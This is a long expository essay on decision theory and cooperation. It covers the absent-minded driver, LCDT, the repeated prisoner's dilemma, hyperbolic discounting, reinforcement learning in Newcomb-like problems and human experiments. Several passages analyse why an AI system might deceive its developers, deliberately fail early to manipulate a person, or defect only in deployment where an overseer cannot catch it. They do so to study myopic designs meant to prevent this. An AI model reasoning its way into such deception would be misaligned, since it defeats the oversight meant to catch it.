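A myopic agent might also refrain from pressing because it doesn't know when it is acting. In a variant of the button game, a press takes 10 points from every agent after period 1,000, including the one who pressed if it is in such a period. If the agent is past period 1,000 with probability z, pressing gains it 1 point for certain and loses it 10z points in expectation, so it refrains when z exceeds 0.1.

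The agent could refrain here even if d and δ were both zero, under either CDT or EDT. It would lose its reason to refrain if it were told that this is period 12. A system that couldn't tell training from deployment might have a similar reason to deceive its developers. If the expected benefit in deployment were large enough, it could outweigh the expected loss in training, even if the system cared only about the present.

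Uncertainty about which act belongs to which agent has the same effect. Alice and Bob play a game in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their acts before assigning the rewards. If only one defects, each now expects 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. Alice therefore cooperates purely for her own immediate reward, because cooperating gives her an expected 1 instead of 0.5 if Bob cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects.

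### The absent-minded driver

Economists have debated a problem in which the agent doesn't know which of two decisions she is making. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced this problem, called the absent-minded driver, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver is on a motorway with two exits that look identical, and when she reaches one, she can't remember whether she has already passed the other. Her payoff is 0 if she leaves at the first exit, 4 if she leaves at the second and 1 if she drives past both.

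Suppose first that she can't choose at random. Before setting out, she plans to continue at both exits, because always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. But when she reaches an exit, she thinks she is equally likely to be at either. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so she wants to abandon her plan, even though she has learned nothing she didn't expect and her preferences haven't changed. If she then reasons that she would also have left at the first exit, she must be at the first exit now, where it is better to continue, so she returns to her original plan and the same argument starts again.

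Random choice allows a better plan. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

Now she arrives at an exit. Under this plan, she always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. The probability that this is the first is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose she reconsiders p, on the assumption that whatever she decides here she also does at the other exit, but keeps the 3/5 fixed. If this is the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². If it is the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Her expected payoff is

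(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. She would now rather leave twice as often as she planned.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. At each exit, the driver controls only what she does there. If she holds the other exit at 2/3, continuing from the first exit is worth (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2. Her expected payoff is then

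(3/5)(2p) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 8/5,

whatever p is. She has no reason to depart from 2/3. At any other planned value she would want to change it. If she had planned to continue more often, she would now prefer to leave, and if she had planned to continue less often, she would prefer to continue.

This treats the driver at each exit as a separate self who takes the other's behaviour as given, much as a causal theorist takes a twin's. Evidential reasoning lets her choice at the other exit vary with her choice at this one. If she reasons this way and weights each possible trip by its probability under p, regardless of how many exits it includes, the expected value is again 4p − 3p², and she continues with probability 2/3. The evidential calculation that gives 1/3 counts a trip twice if it reaches the second exit, once for each exit she visits. The correlation between her two choices causes no error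 as long as her probabilities fit the way she uses it.

*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* traces the difficulty to how Piccione and Rubinstein set up the problem. It argues that a decision problem should never put two choices that the agent can't tell apart on the same path, and that following this rule removes the paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that they had wanted to show that the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall has major problems. The criticism largely supports their point, because the answer depends on details that the usual model leaves open.

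### A theory that ignores other agents' responses

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests giving AI systems a "dumb decision theory". An agent with this theory would defect against its copies, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, refuse the counterfactual mugger and never doubt which agent it was. It would also never become or build a different kind of agent. CDT meets most of these conditions but not the last, because a CDT agent can gain by rewriting itself before a predictor examines it. One reader objected that being certain which agent it is isn't enough, because an agent could be certain that it was in a simulation.

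*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes lonely causal decision theory (LCDT). The agent starts with a causal graph, as under CDT. It then finds every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own later ones, and cuts the last arrow on each path. It therefore assumes that nothing it does can influence what anyone else decides, or what it will decide later, and it assigns fixed probabilities to those decisions.

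The proposal deals with deception that works through ordinary influence, which CDT doesn't prevent. Suppose an agent earns points each time it matches a person's choice. In the last round, the person will copy the agent's choice if the agent has failed to match in every earlier round, and will choose at random otherwise. If a match in the last round is worth more than twice all the earlier ones together, an agent that cares about the whole series should fail on purpose under both CDT and EDT. Under LCDT, the agent assumes that its early failures can't affect the person's last choice, so it tries to match in every round.

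Another test resembles the absent-minded driver. The agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game, because an overseer catches the agent. Defecting in deployment earns 4 points, and never defecting earns nothing. If there is one stage of each kind and the agent cooperates with probability c, its expected reward is (1 − c) + 4c(1 − c), which is highest when it defects 5/8 of the time (c = 3/8). (The essay gives 1/3, which is how often the driver should leave the motorway with the standard payoffs.) Under LCDT, the agent assumes that its behaviour in training can't affect the overseer. It is therefore indifferent in training but prefers to defect in deployment, so it always defects. The designers want this, because the overseer then catches it in training.

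An agent using LCDT can still care about future rewards. In the button game, a press reduces the next agent's reward, and this effect doesn't pass through anyone's decision, so the agent has no arrow to cut. If δ is above 0.1, it refrains from pressing. To make it press reliably, a designer would also have to set δ to zero.

The theory has a serious drawback. An LCDT agent that wants a person to open a door sees no point in asking, because the request could work only by influencing the person's decision. For the same reason, it is indifferent between a good answer and a bad one if a human has to read the answer before approving it. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* therefore recommends such agents mainly as simulators, which predict what a person or group would do without trying to influence them. A CDT agent might tamper with its own model of those people to make them easier to predict, but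 an LCDT agent sees no benefit in doing so.

The protection also depends on which parts of the graph the agent labels as decisions. If it models a person as a collection of physical mechanisms rather than as an agent, it cuts no arrows and can manipulate the person as freely as under CDT. Humans tend to see agents everywhere, and the essay expresses the hope that an AI system could learn this habit from them. A system that labelled too much as an agent would be safer but even less useful, because it would see fewer ways to affect anything.

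### One person's choices on different days

People face a version of this problem when they try to resist temptation. In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Bermúdez contrasts exponential and hyperbolic discounting of future rewards. Under exponential discounting, each further day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor, δ. Someone who prefers $10 today to $11 tomorrow will also prefer $10 in 100 days to $11 in 101 days. But most people would wait the extra day in the second case, even if they wouldn't in the first. Hyperbolic discounting captures this by dividing a reward's value by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures impatience.

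Such preferences reverse as a reward comes closer. A person may pay a little today to secure the $11, and then pay again on day 100 to take the $10. A standard justification of discounting is that one's future self is less closely connected to one's present self. Ahmed (2018) argues that this justification supports only a form of discounting that others could exploit. It is uncertain how often such reversals happen. *Four days later in Cincinnati*, by Read, Frederick and Airoldi, followed people over time and found no evidence of the reversals that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

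Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, nevertheless uses hyperbolic discounting to explain willpower. His idea is that people group similar choices into a bundle and treat today's choice as a test of how they will act in the rest. Suppose that on each of five working days, someone can watch another television episode during her coffee break, worth 10 immediately, or get back to work, worth 18 the next day. With k = 1 per day, the work is worth 18/2 = 9 to her now, so she watches the episode. But for the whole week, five episodes are worth

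10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 22.8

to her today, and five days of work are worth

18 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 26.1.

The work is better when she evaluates the days as a bundle. Bundling wouldn't help if she discounted exponentially at δ = 0.5, because she would value the work at 9 for every 10 she got from the episodes, however many days she included.

But bundling alone doesn't give her a reason to resist today. She would do even better, at 27.1, by watching today's episode and working on the other four days. She needs a reason to think that if she makes an exception today, she will make others later. Let d be the increase in the probability that she resists on each later day if she resists today. By her present standards, she loses 1 by resisting today and would gain about 4.27 by resisting on all four later days. She should therefore resist today if 4.27d is greater than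 1, that is, if d is above about 0.23.

To resist, the television watcher needs concern for the future as well as correlation. The myopic agent in the button game needed only correlation, because its predecessor's restraint raised its present reward. The television watcher gains from the restraint of her later selves, so if she cared only about today, she would give in even if d were 1.

Ahmed's *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018) treats such cases as ones where EDT and CDT differ. According to Pettigrew's summary in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Ahmed doubts that resisting once does much to make a person resist later, but thinks it is evidence that she will. This may be enough reason to resist under EDT, but under CDT she gives in. Pettigrew notes that someone who is sure that it is rational to resist could take this as support for EDT, while someone already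 convinced of EDT could conclude that it is rational to resist.

A causal theorist can reply that today's choice does affect later ones. Giving in today may make a person less confident that she can keep to a plan, so keeping to it seems less worthwhile tomorrow. Ainslie's account fits this reply well, because he holds that a person's expectations about her own behaviour help to determine it. If d comes entirely from this influence, she resists under both theories. Ahmed's case for EDT depends on there being people whose choice today is evidence about their later choices but doesn't change them.

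Such people may have weaker evidence than the argument suggests. Suppose the watcher has a fixed but unknown tendency to resist, and at first considers every tendency equally likely. After she has observed herself for n days, d is 1/(n + 3). It starts at 1/3, the same as for two tosses of a coin of unknown bias, which is enough for her to resist. But self-knowledge weakens the correlation, as in the tickle defence, and after two days of observation d is only 1/5, so she gives in.

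A strict personal rule can have the opposite effect. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have a rule that she never breaks, or to have no rule and resist a second episode on only 20% of days. At the start, d is about 0.67. After five days without a lapse, she is almost certain that she has the rule, but one lapse would prove that she doesn't. The probability that she resists on any later day would then fall from nearly 1 to 0.2, so d is close to 0.8. Each day she keeps to the rule therefore makes an exception look slightly worse.

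## What changes when the problem is repeated?

The television watcher's later selves can't punish her for what she does today, but a partner in a repeated game can. Suppose two players meet in a prisoner's dilemma round after round, and one of them follows a strategy called Grim. It cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on it defects for ever. Let T be what a lone defector gets, R what each player gets if both cooperate, and P what each gets if both defect. An agent who always cooperates with this partner receives

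R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If she defects, she gets T once. After that she can do no better than defect against a defector, so her total is

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which means

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2, the same number that d has to exceed in the one-shot game.

The numbers agree because defecting is worth the same weighted average of T and P in both games. Suppose that in the one-shot game the other player will cooperate if the agent does, and will defect with probability d if she defects. Defecting is worth (1 − d)T + dP, which is the repeated-game expression with d in place of δ. But in the one-shot game she gets either T or P, and d is the probability of P. In the repeated game she gets T first and P in every later round, and δ determines how much the later rounds matter to her.

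The agreement also depends on the payoffs and on whether Grim is still cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold against Grim is again 1/2, but the one-shot game has no single threshold for d. Once Grim has started to defect, no δ is high enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

In a repeated game, the discount factor δ can reflect both how much the agent cares about the next round and how likely it is that there will be one. If she values next-round payoffs at 0.9 of present ones and the game continues with probability 0.8, δ is 0.72. When the other player punishes defection in later rounds, her defection causes that punishment, so EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend cooperating if δ is high enough. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if both players always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

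### What each reason depends on

An agent who cooperates to avoid punishment needs future rounds that she cares about and a partner who can see her past moves and will respond to them, while an agent who cooperates because of correlation needs only a partner who is sufficiently like her. The table compares a CDT agent with δ = 0.9 who faces Grim and a myopic EDT agent who faces an exact copy of herself. Both games use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

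| Situation | Patient CDT agent against Grim | Myopic EDT agent against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| There is no known last round, and both see past moves | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| She knows that this is the last round | Defects | Cooperates |
| Her partner can't see what she does | Defects | Cooperates |
| She sees her partner's present move before choosing | Cooperates | Defects |

In a game of exactly ten rounds against Grim, a patient CDT agent should cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth. If its partner is another CDT agent and each knows how the other reasons, both will defect in the tenth round whatever happens earlier. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't earn cooperation in the tenth, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two copies that follow EDT can avoid this, because each still expects the other to match its choice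 in the tenth round.

An agent can also have both reasons to cooperate. Suppose her partner plays Grim but, if she defects, also defects in the same round with probability d. Under EDT, the weight on T is then (1 − δ)(1 − d), and with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 she should cooperate if this is at most 1/2. If δ and d are both 0.3, either one alone would leave the weight at 0.7, but together they reduce it to 0.49, so she cooperates. Under CDT she would ignore d and defect.

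### Relatedness and reciprocity

Biologists make a similar distinction when they explain how cooperation evolves. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) roughly divides the explanations into reciprocity, which in its direct form relies on repeated interactions, and assortment, in which cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* adds partner choice as another category.

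In assortment, the counterpart of d is relatedness, r. In a one-shot game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by k and raises the partner's by g, cooperators do better on average than defectors when r exceeds k/g, the same threshold as for d. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton. The organisms don't have to reason about evidence, because natural selection depends on how well each type does on average, and that average already reflects which partners the type tends to meet.

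A little assortment goes much further when relatives meet repeatedly. Take a population of defectors, and let a few reciprocators appear who cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Let r be the probability that a reciprocator meets another reciprocator, and δ the probability of a further round. Two reciprocators gain g − k from each other in every round, for an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds, while one who meets a defector loses k once. With k = 1 and g = 2, the reciprocators spread if

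r/(1 − δ) > 1 − r.

Without repetition, r has to exceed 1/2. If δ is 0.9, r has to exceed only 1/11. But if r is zero, the newcomers can't start to spread, however long the games last.

Cooperation is also unstable under repetition without assortment. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) models this case with mutations that can produce any strategy a machine with a finite number of internal states could carry out. The populations switched back and forth between cooperation and defection indefinitely, and defection was substantially more common. In a population of reciprocators, for instance, individuals who always cooperate do equally well, so their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors can then exploit them and take over. The defectors are vulnerable in turn to strategies that defect first but respond to cooperation, which do no worse among defectors and make it easier for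 more cooperative types to spread. Adding a small amount of assortment produced high levels of cooperation, mostly through strategies that respond to what the partner does.

The outcome may depend on how one models evolution. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about reciprocity. The population structure that brings relatives together can also hinder cooperation, so r doesn't capture all of structure's effects. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) notes that members of cooperative groups are more likely to be imitated, but that dividing a population into groups leaves each individual with fewer competitors. In a small group, an individual can get ahead by holding its neighbours back, so strategies that aim to beat the partner do better, and the overall effect on cooperation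 may be negative. *Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) models individuals who interact only with their neighbours on a network. Under two of the usual rules for how strategies spread, reciprocity was harder to keep stable on the network than in a fully mixed population.

### Playing against a known punisher

When two people cooperate in a repeated game, it is hard to tell whether they are responding to δ, to their beliefs about each other or to concern for each other. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, ruled out most of these explanations by having people play against a robot that followed Grim. Before the games began, they explained the strategy to the subjects and tested whether the subjects understood it. The screen also showed the robot's next move before the subject chose, so d was zero.

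Each player earned 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator 15. The threshold for δ is therefore (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) = 0.5. Subjects always knew δ, which here was the probability that the game would continue for another round. Each subject played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. To maximise expected earnings, a subject should have cooperated in every round if δ was above 0.5 and defected in every round if it was below.

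Duffy and colleagues tested 100 students supervised by video call, 149 online workers, and later another 101 students in a laboratory. The laboratory group played longer games on average. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round at the lowest and highest δ each group faced.

| Group | Lowest δ | Highest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Students, by video call | 9.5% at 0.1 | 76% at 0.7 |
| Online workers | 25.5% at 0.1 | 74% at 0.7 |
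| Students, in the laboratory | 15% at 0.1 | 78% at 0.85 |

So people respond to δ gradually, with no sharp change at 0.5. At δ = 0.4, over half of the subjects in the first two groups cooperated, although they should have defected. Still, the students on video calls responded to δ much more strongly than human players do when paired with each other. Duffy and colleagues calculate from earlier experiments that inexperienced pairs would cooperate in 45.5% of first rounds at δ = 0.1 and 56% at δ = 0.7. Uncertainty about the partner seems to hide much of the effect of δ.

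Only two of the 100 students, one of the 149 online workers and three of the 101 laboratory students played perfectly. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting, which could only lose them points because the robot never cooperates again once a player has defected. Many also cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently guessing that the game was about to end. Such guesses had no basis, because the chance of the game ending was the same in every round. Yet among the students on video calls, the share of games with this pattern rose from 10% in the first half of the session to 14% in the second.

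The cooperation at δ = 0.1 is a useful measure of error, because it can't come from correlation with the robot and few people are likely to have cared about the robot's points. At that δ, cooperating once and then defecting earns 36 fewer points on average than defecting at once. A point was worth a cent, and the experimenters paid for only one of the four games at each δ, so the mistake cost about 9 cents on average. With stakes that small, some people will cooperate for no good reason, so even 10% or 25% cooperation among strangers in a one-shot game is weak evidence of evidential reasoning.

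Duffy and colleagues also gave the first two groups a test of whether people check their intuitive answers. Among low scorers, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more, although the evidence for this was weaker among the online workers. Among high scorers, patience made no difference. The high scorers seem to have been right to ignore it, because subjects received all their money after the session. A high δ meant that another round was likely, not that subjects had to wait longer for the money. Low scorers may have brought a habit from ordinary life, where the rewards of cooperation usually come later.

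### Repeating the counterfactual mugging

Suppose the predictor from the counterfactual mugging returns every day and tosses a new coin. *Counterfactual Mugging* calculates that a policy of paying is worth $4,950, which is now also what someone who always pays will earn per round in the long run. On average, she receives $10,000 on half the days and gives up $100 on the others. After ten rounds she is behind only if all ten coins landed tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance. She can expect to receive the prize that justifies paying on another day, whereas in the one-shot problem that prize lies in a branch that didn't happen.

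An agent who gives other branches no weight (w = 0) can therefore have ordinary reasons to pay. Say the predictor goes by her record and, once she has refused, never again expects her to pay. If she pays $100 today and keeps paying, the later rounds are worth

4,950δ/(1 − δ).

This exceeds $100 if δ is above about 0.02. She should pay under both CDT and EDT, since refusing would cause her to lose the later prizes. She would have the same reason to cooperate with Grim.

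Her reasons are different if the predictor ignores the record and examines her character afresh each day. Her act today may then have no influence on later forecasts. If it has none, CDT tells her to refuse when today's coin lands tails, though she would want to become someone who pays from tomorrow. Under EDT, paying today may be evidence that she will pay on other days, and therefore that the predictor will expect her to. If δ is 0.9, the later rounds are worth $44,550 to someone who always pays and nothing to someone who always refuses. EDT therefore recommends paying today if doing so raises the probability that she always pays by more than about 0.2 percentage points. This reason to pay requires some correlation and some concern for the future, but still no concern for branches that didn't happen.

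If she knows that today's round is the last and that the coin has landed tails, then with w = 0 she refuses, no matter how well paying has served her so far. People who pay in the repeated game do well, but this isn't evidence that a rational agent must care about other branches, because an agent who doesn't care about them can do equally well. The success of paying in the repeated game may, however, explain why paying in the one-shot case appeals to people. Someone who thinks of the mugging as one of many similar deals is counting later gains that the one-shot problem excludes.

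Some defenders of paying question whether a pure one-shot case makes sense. They argue that an agent has to learn how to reason from experience with similar problems, so we can't expect anything in particular from one that has never faced anything like the mugging. But an agent could learn about the game by watching others play or from a trustworthy witness, and then face it once herself. An experienced agent also faces a one-shot decision in the last round of a long series. Neither kind of experience determines what w should be.

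### What trial and error does to correlation

A program that learns from rewards could get the repeated mugging wrong. Suppose it keeps one average of what it receives when it pays and another of what it receives when it refuses. Paying always loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it learns to refuse. The $10,000 arrives on days when the program makes no choice, so it is never counted in either average. If the program instead tried each policy for a few hundred days and compared the totals, it would learn to pay.

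*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this difference between learning the value of acts and learning the value of policies. In these environments, rewards depend on the act and also directly on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the learner chooses each act. In the paper's example, engineers test careful and aggressive driving in a self-driving car on randomly chosen days. If other drivers can't tell which style is being tested, careful driving might look best. But once everyone knows that cars of this type are always careful, people start cutting in front of them, and journeys take much longer than they did in the test.

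In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability x that the learner will take only the opaque box, and fills that box with probability x. Taking one box is worth 10x on average, and taking both is worth 10x + 5. A learner that estimates the value of each act finds that taking both is always better by 5, so it takes both more often until x falls to zero and it gets 5 per round. The average reward from a policy is 5 + 5x, so a learner that always took one box would get 10.

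Bell and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every act the learner takes under the policy is the best available, given that it follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimate. The learner must also keep trying every act. If it stops taking both boxes early enough, it might go on taking one box because it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

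The result depends on whether the predictor responds to the learner's policy or to each act. If it responds to the policy, taking both boxes as a random experiment hardly changes x, so the forecast doesn't change either, and d is zero given the policy. But if the predictor forecast each act with 99% accuracy, even the random ones, the opaque box would be full in 99% of the rounds where the learner took one box and 1% of those where it took both. The learner would then discover that taking one box is better. Random experiments therefore remove the correlation only if the predictor responds to the policy. Bell and colleagues think this kind of predictor is more realistic for AI systems, since someone who has a program's source code may know its probabilities without being able to foresee each random choice.

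Two copies of a learner are in a similar position if they share a policy but make their random choices independently. Bell and colleagues show that in a symmetric game against such a copy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. The copies can therefore settle only on defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 1 per round if the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. In a game where they get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise, they may settle on *b*. Neither would gain by switching alone, but each would earn twice as much if both switched.

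This seems at odds with the experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which a Q-learning program sometimes cooperated with its own previous choice. But that program's estimates combined results from periods of cooperation and periods of defection. Once a program has a stable policy and accurate estimates, its estimated value for defecting is higher than for cooperating. By Bell and colleagues' argument, such cooperation can last only while the policy keeps changing or the estimates lag behind it.

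Some learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimate can't do this, so it keeps switching which city it favors. In a version where Aleppo was slightly less deadly, simulated learners usually did settle if they chose each city with a probability that rose with its estimate, and if their choices became less random slowly enough. In a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that chose with the same probabilities, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, simulated learners went through longer and longer cycles.

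Learners can avoid these problems by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners come to choose the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that also evaluates policies but, where it has no basis for assigning probabilities, picks the one that does best in the worst case it can't rule out. In their Newcomb problem the prizes are 1 and 10, so for one-boxing to do better on average, d has to exceed 1/10, meaning the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

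This test shows that evaluating policies is enough to get the larger prize, but Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and its caution about worst cases had no effect. The agent also updates in an unusual way. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent keeps a record of what it would have received there, so that its later choices fit its original plan. This resembles how an updateless agent gives such branches full weight, but the agent in the Newcomb test observes nothing before it chooses, so the test doesn't show what difference the record makes.

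*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that an agent who follows EDT can also estimate the probabilities she needs by watching similar agents in the same problem and noting what they observed, did and received. The 100 pairs of players provided evidence of this kind. Because nobody randomises the choices she watches, the correlation between paired players' choices survives in her data, but unfortunately so does the correlation between smoking and cancer in the lesion problem.

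### Evidence from one's own future acts

Under EDT, an agent treats her present act as evidence. If she has a series of choices to make, she could treat her future acts as evidence too. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines two versions of EDT that differ on whether she does. In action-evidential decision theory, she predicts what she will observe next from her past and the act she is about to perform. In policy-evidential decision theory, she also uses everything she plans to do later, including what she would do in situations that may never arise.

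Their example involves a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it. If she stays at home, she may meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. To see how the versions differ, suppose half of all people have the parasite, the illness is as bad as losing 10, and the doctor charges 4. Four in five carriers would pet a kitten, compared with one in five other people, and the chance of meeting one is 10%. She wouldn't pet the kitten under either version, because petting is worth only 1 and would be strong evidence that she has the parasite.

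If she uses only her next act, she learns nothing about the parasite until a kitten turns up. Staying at home has an expected cost of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, which is more than the doctor's cost of 4, so she goes to the doctor. If she uses her whole policy, she takes into account that she wouldn't pet a kitten, even though she will probably never meet one. That lowers the probability that she has the parasite to 20% and the expected cost of the illness to 2, so she stays at home. But if people refrain because they follow this theory, and not because they are healthy, half of them still have the parasite, and staying at home costs them 5 on average instead of 4.

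Such an agent might also try to manipulate her beliefs by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains, so that rain seems less likely. Everitt and colleagues exclude most such plans by requiring that she would actually carry them out. If it did rain, the odd act would usually not be the best one, so she can't count on performing it. The requirement doesn't solve the kitten case, because under EDT she would in fact refrain.

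CDT has only one natural extension to sequences of decisions. When a causal theorist evaluates a future act, she imagines setting it independently of its usual causes, so she gains no evidence from it about what she will observe before she acts. Everitt and colleagues prove that evaluating the next act and evaluating the whole policy lead to the same predictions.

Following either theory can cost an agent money when she faces a sequence of decisions. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Under either version of EDT she declines, since she will take one box anyway. Under CDT, if the predictor hasn't yet made its forecast, she signs, paying to stop herself from doing what she would otherwise consider rational. The fine makes taking one box the better act, the predictor foresees this, and she leaves with $700,000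 instead of the $1,000 she would have got without the contract.

In another variation, she may look into the opaque box before choosing. Under CDT she doesn't mind whether she looks, because she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Under both versions of EDT she refuses to look, because once she saw the contents, her choice would no longer be evidence about them and she would take both boxes. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, she expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

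## Do people and language models act on correlation?

In one well-known experiment, people cooperated most often when they didn't know what the other player had done. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, had 80 students play a series of one-shot games by computer, with a different opponent each time. Six of the games were prisoner's dilemmas. Students played each of these three times, once without knowing the opponent's move, once after learning that the opponent had cooperated, and once after learning that the opponent had defected. In a typical game, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator 25.

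Students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew that the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. In a quarter of cases, a student defected when she knew the opponent's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when she didn't know it.

Someone who follows CDT and cares only about her own points would defect all three times. Generosity alone doesn't explain the pattern, since a generous student would have the most reason to cooperate with an opponent she knew had cooperated. But EDT recommends this pattern to a selfish player who thinks others choose as she does. Learning the opponent's move reduces d to zero, so she defects. Without that information, the payoffs above make cooperating better if d exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on how likely defectors are to meet cooperators.

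A student who knew nothing about the other players could easily have reached that threshold. If she treated her own choice like the first toss of a coin of unknown bias, d would be 1/3, and cooperating would be worth about 58 points and defecting about 48. But the correlation would come only from her ignorance. If she had already seen eight other students choose, d would fall to 1/11, and she should defect. If strangers were paired at random, someone who knew the overall rate of cooperation would learn nothing about her partner's choice from her own.

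Shafir and Tversky didn't think that their students were calculating in this way. They suggested "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the opponent's, though they don't really believe it can. They also suggested that uncertainty keeps people from considering each of the opponent's possible moves in turn. A student who knows the opponent's move easily sees that defecting earns more. If she doesn't know it, she may only compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

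Later experiments found the same order, but the size of the gap sometimes differed. The figures for Li and Taplin (2002) and Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006) come from a comparison in *A Quantum Probability Explanation for Violations of "Rational" Decision Theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2009).

| Rate of cooperation | Opponent known to defect | Opponent known to cooperate | Opponent's move unknown |
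|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Li and Taplin | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |

Two further experiments count against the evidential explanation. Rachel Croson (2000), in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, found that people defected more often if they first had to state what they expected the other player to do. Stating a guess shouldn't remove the correlation, since it doesn't tell a player what the other has done, but it does prompt her to think through the cases. Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998), in *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the order of play without revealing any moves. People cooperated more when the other player had yet to choose than when the other had already chosen. The order makes no difference under EDT if the correlation is the same, but it would matter to someone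 who vaguely felt she could still affect the other's choice.

Shafir and Tversky also gave their students a version of Newcomb's problem. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 points or nothing, depending on what a computer program had predicted from the student's earlier choices. They told the students that 92% of people who took only the second box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. The difference d was therefore 0.75, far above the threshold of 20/250 = 0.08. About 65% of the students took only the second box. The rest took both, even though the correlation was strong and they had been told the program's record.

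### Good news and like-minded strangers

Some people act on a correlation even when a common cause obviously explains it. George Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies*, asked students to hold an arm in very cold water before and after exercise. Between the two trials, they told some students that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart. Keeping an arm in the water can't improve anyone's heart, so doing it to get a better result is much like abstaining in the smoking lesion problem. But 29 of the 38 students denied having tried to change their tolerance. A student who knows she changed it on purpose can explain her result without assuming her heart is healthy, so the result reassures her only if she hides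 her motive from herself.

In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky described an election between two parties with the same number of supporters. People who read that turnout among each party's supporters would decide the result were more willing to vote than people who read that unaligned voters would decide it. One vote has the same tiny effect either way. But when supporters' turnout decides the result, a supporter can take her own decision to vote as a sign that people like her are voting too.

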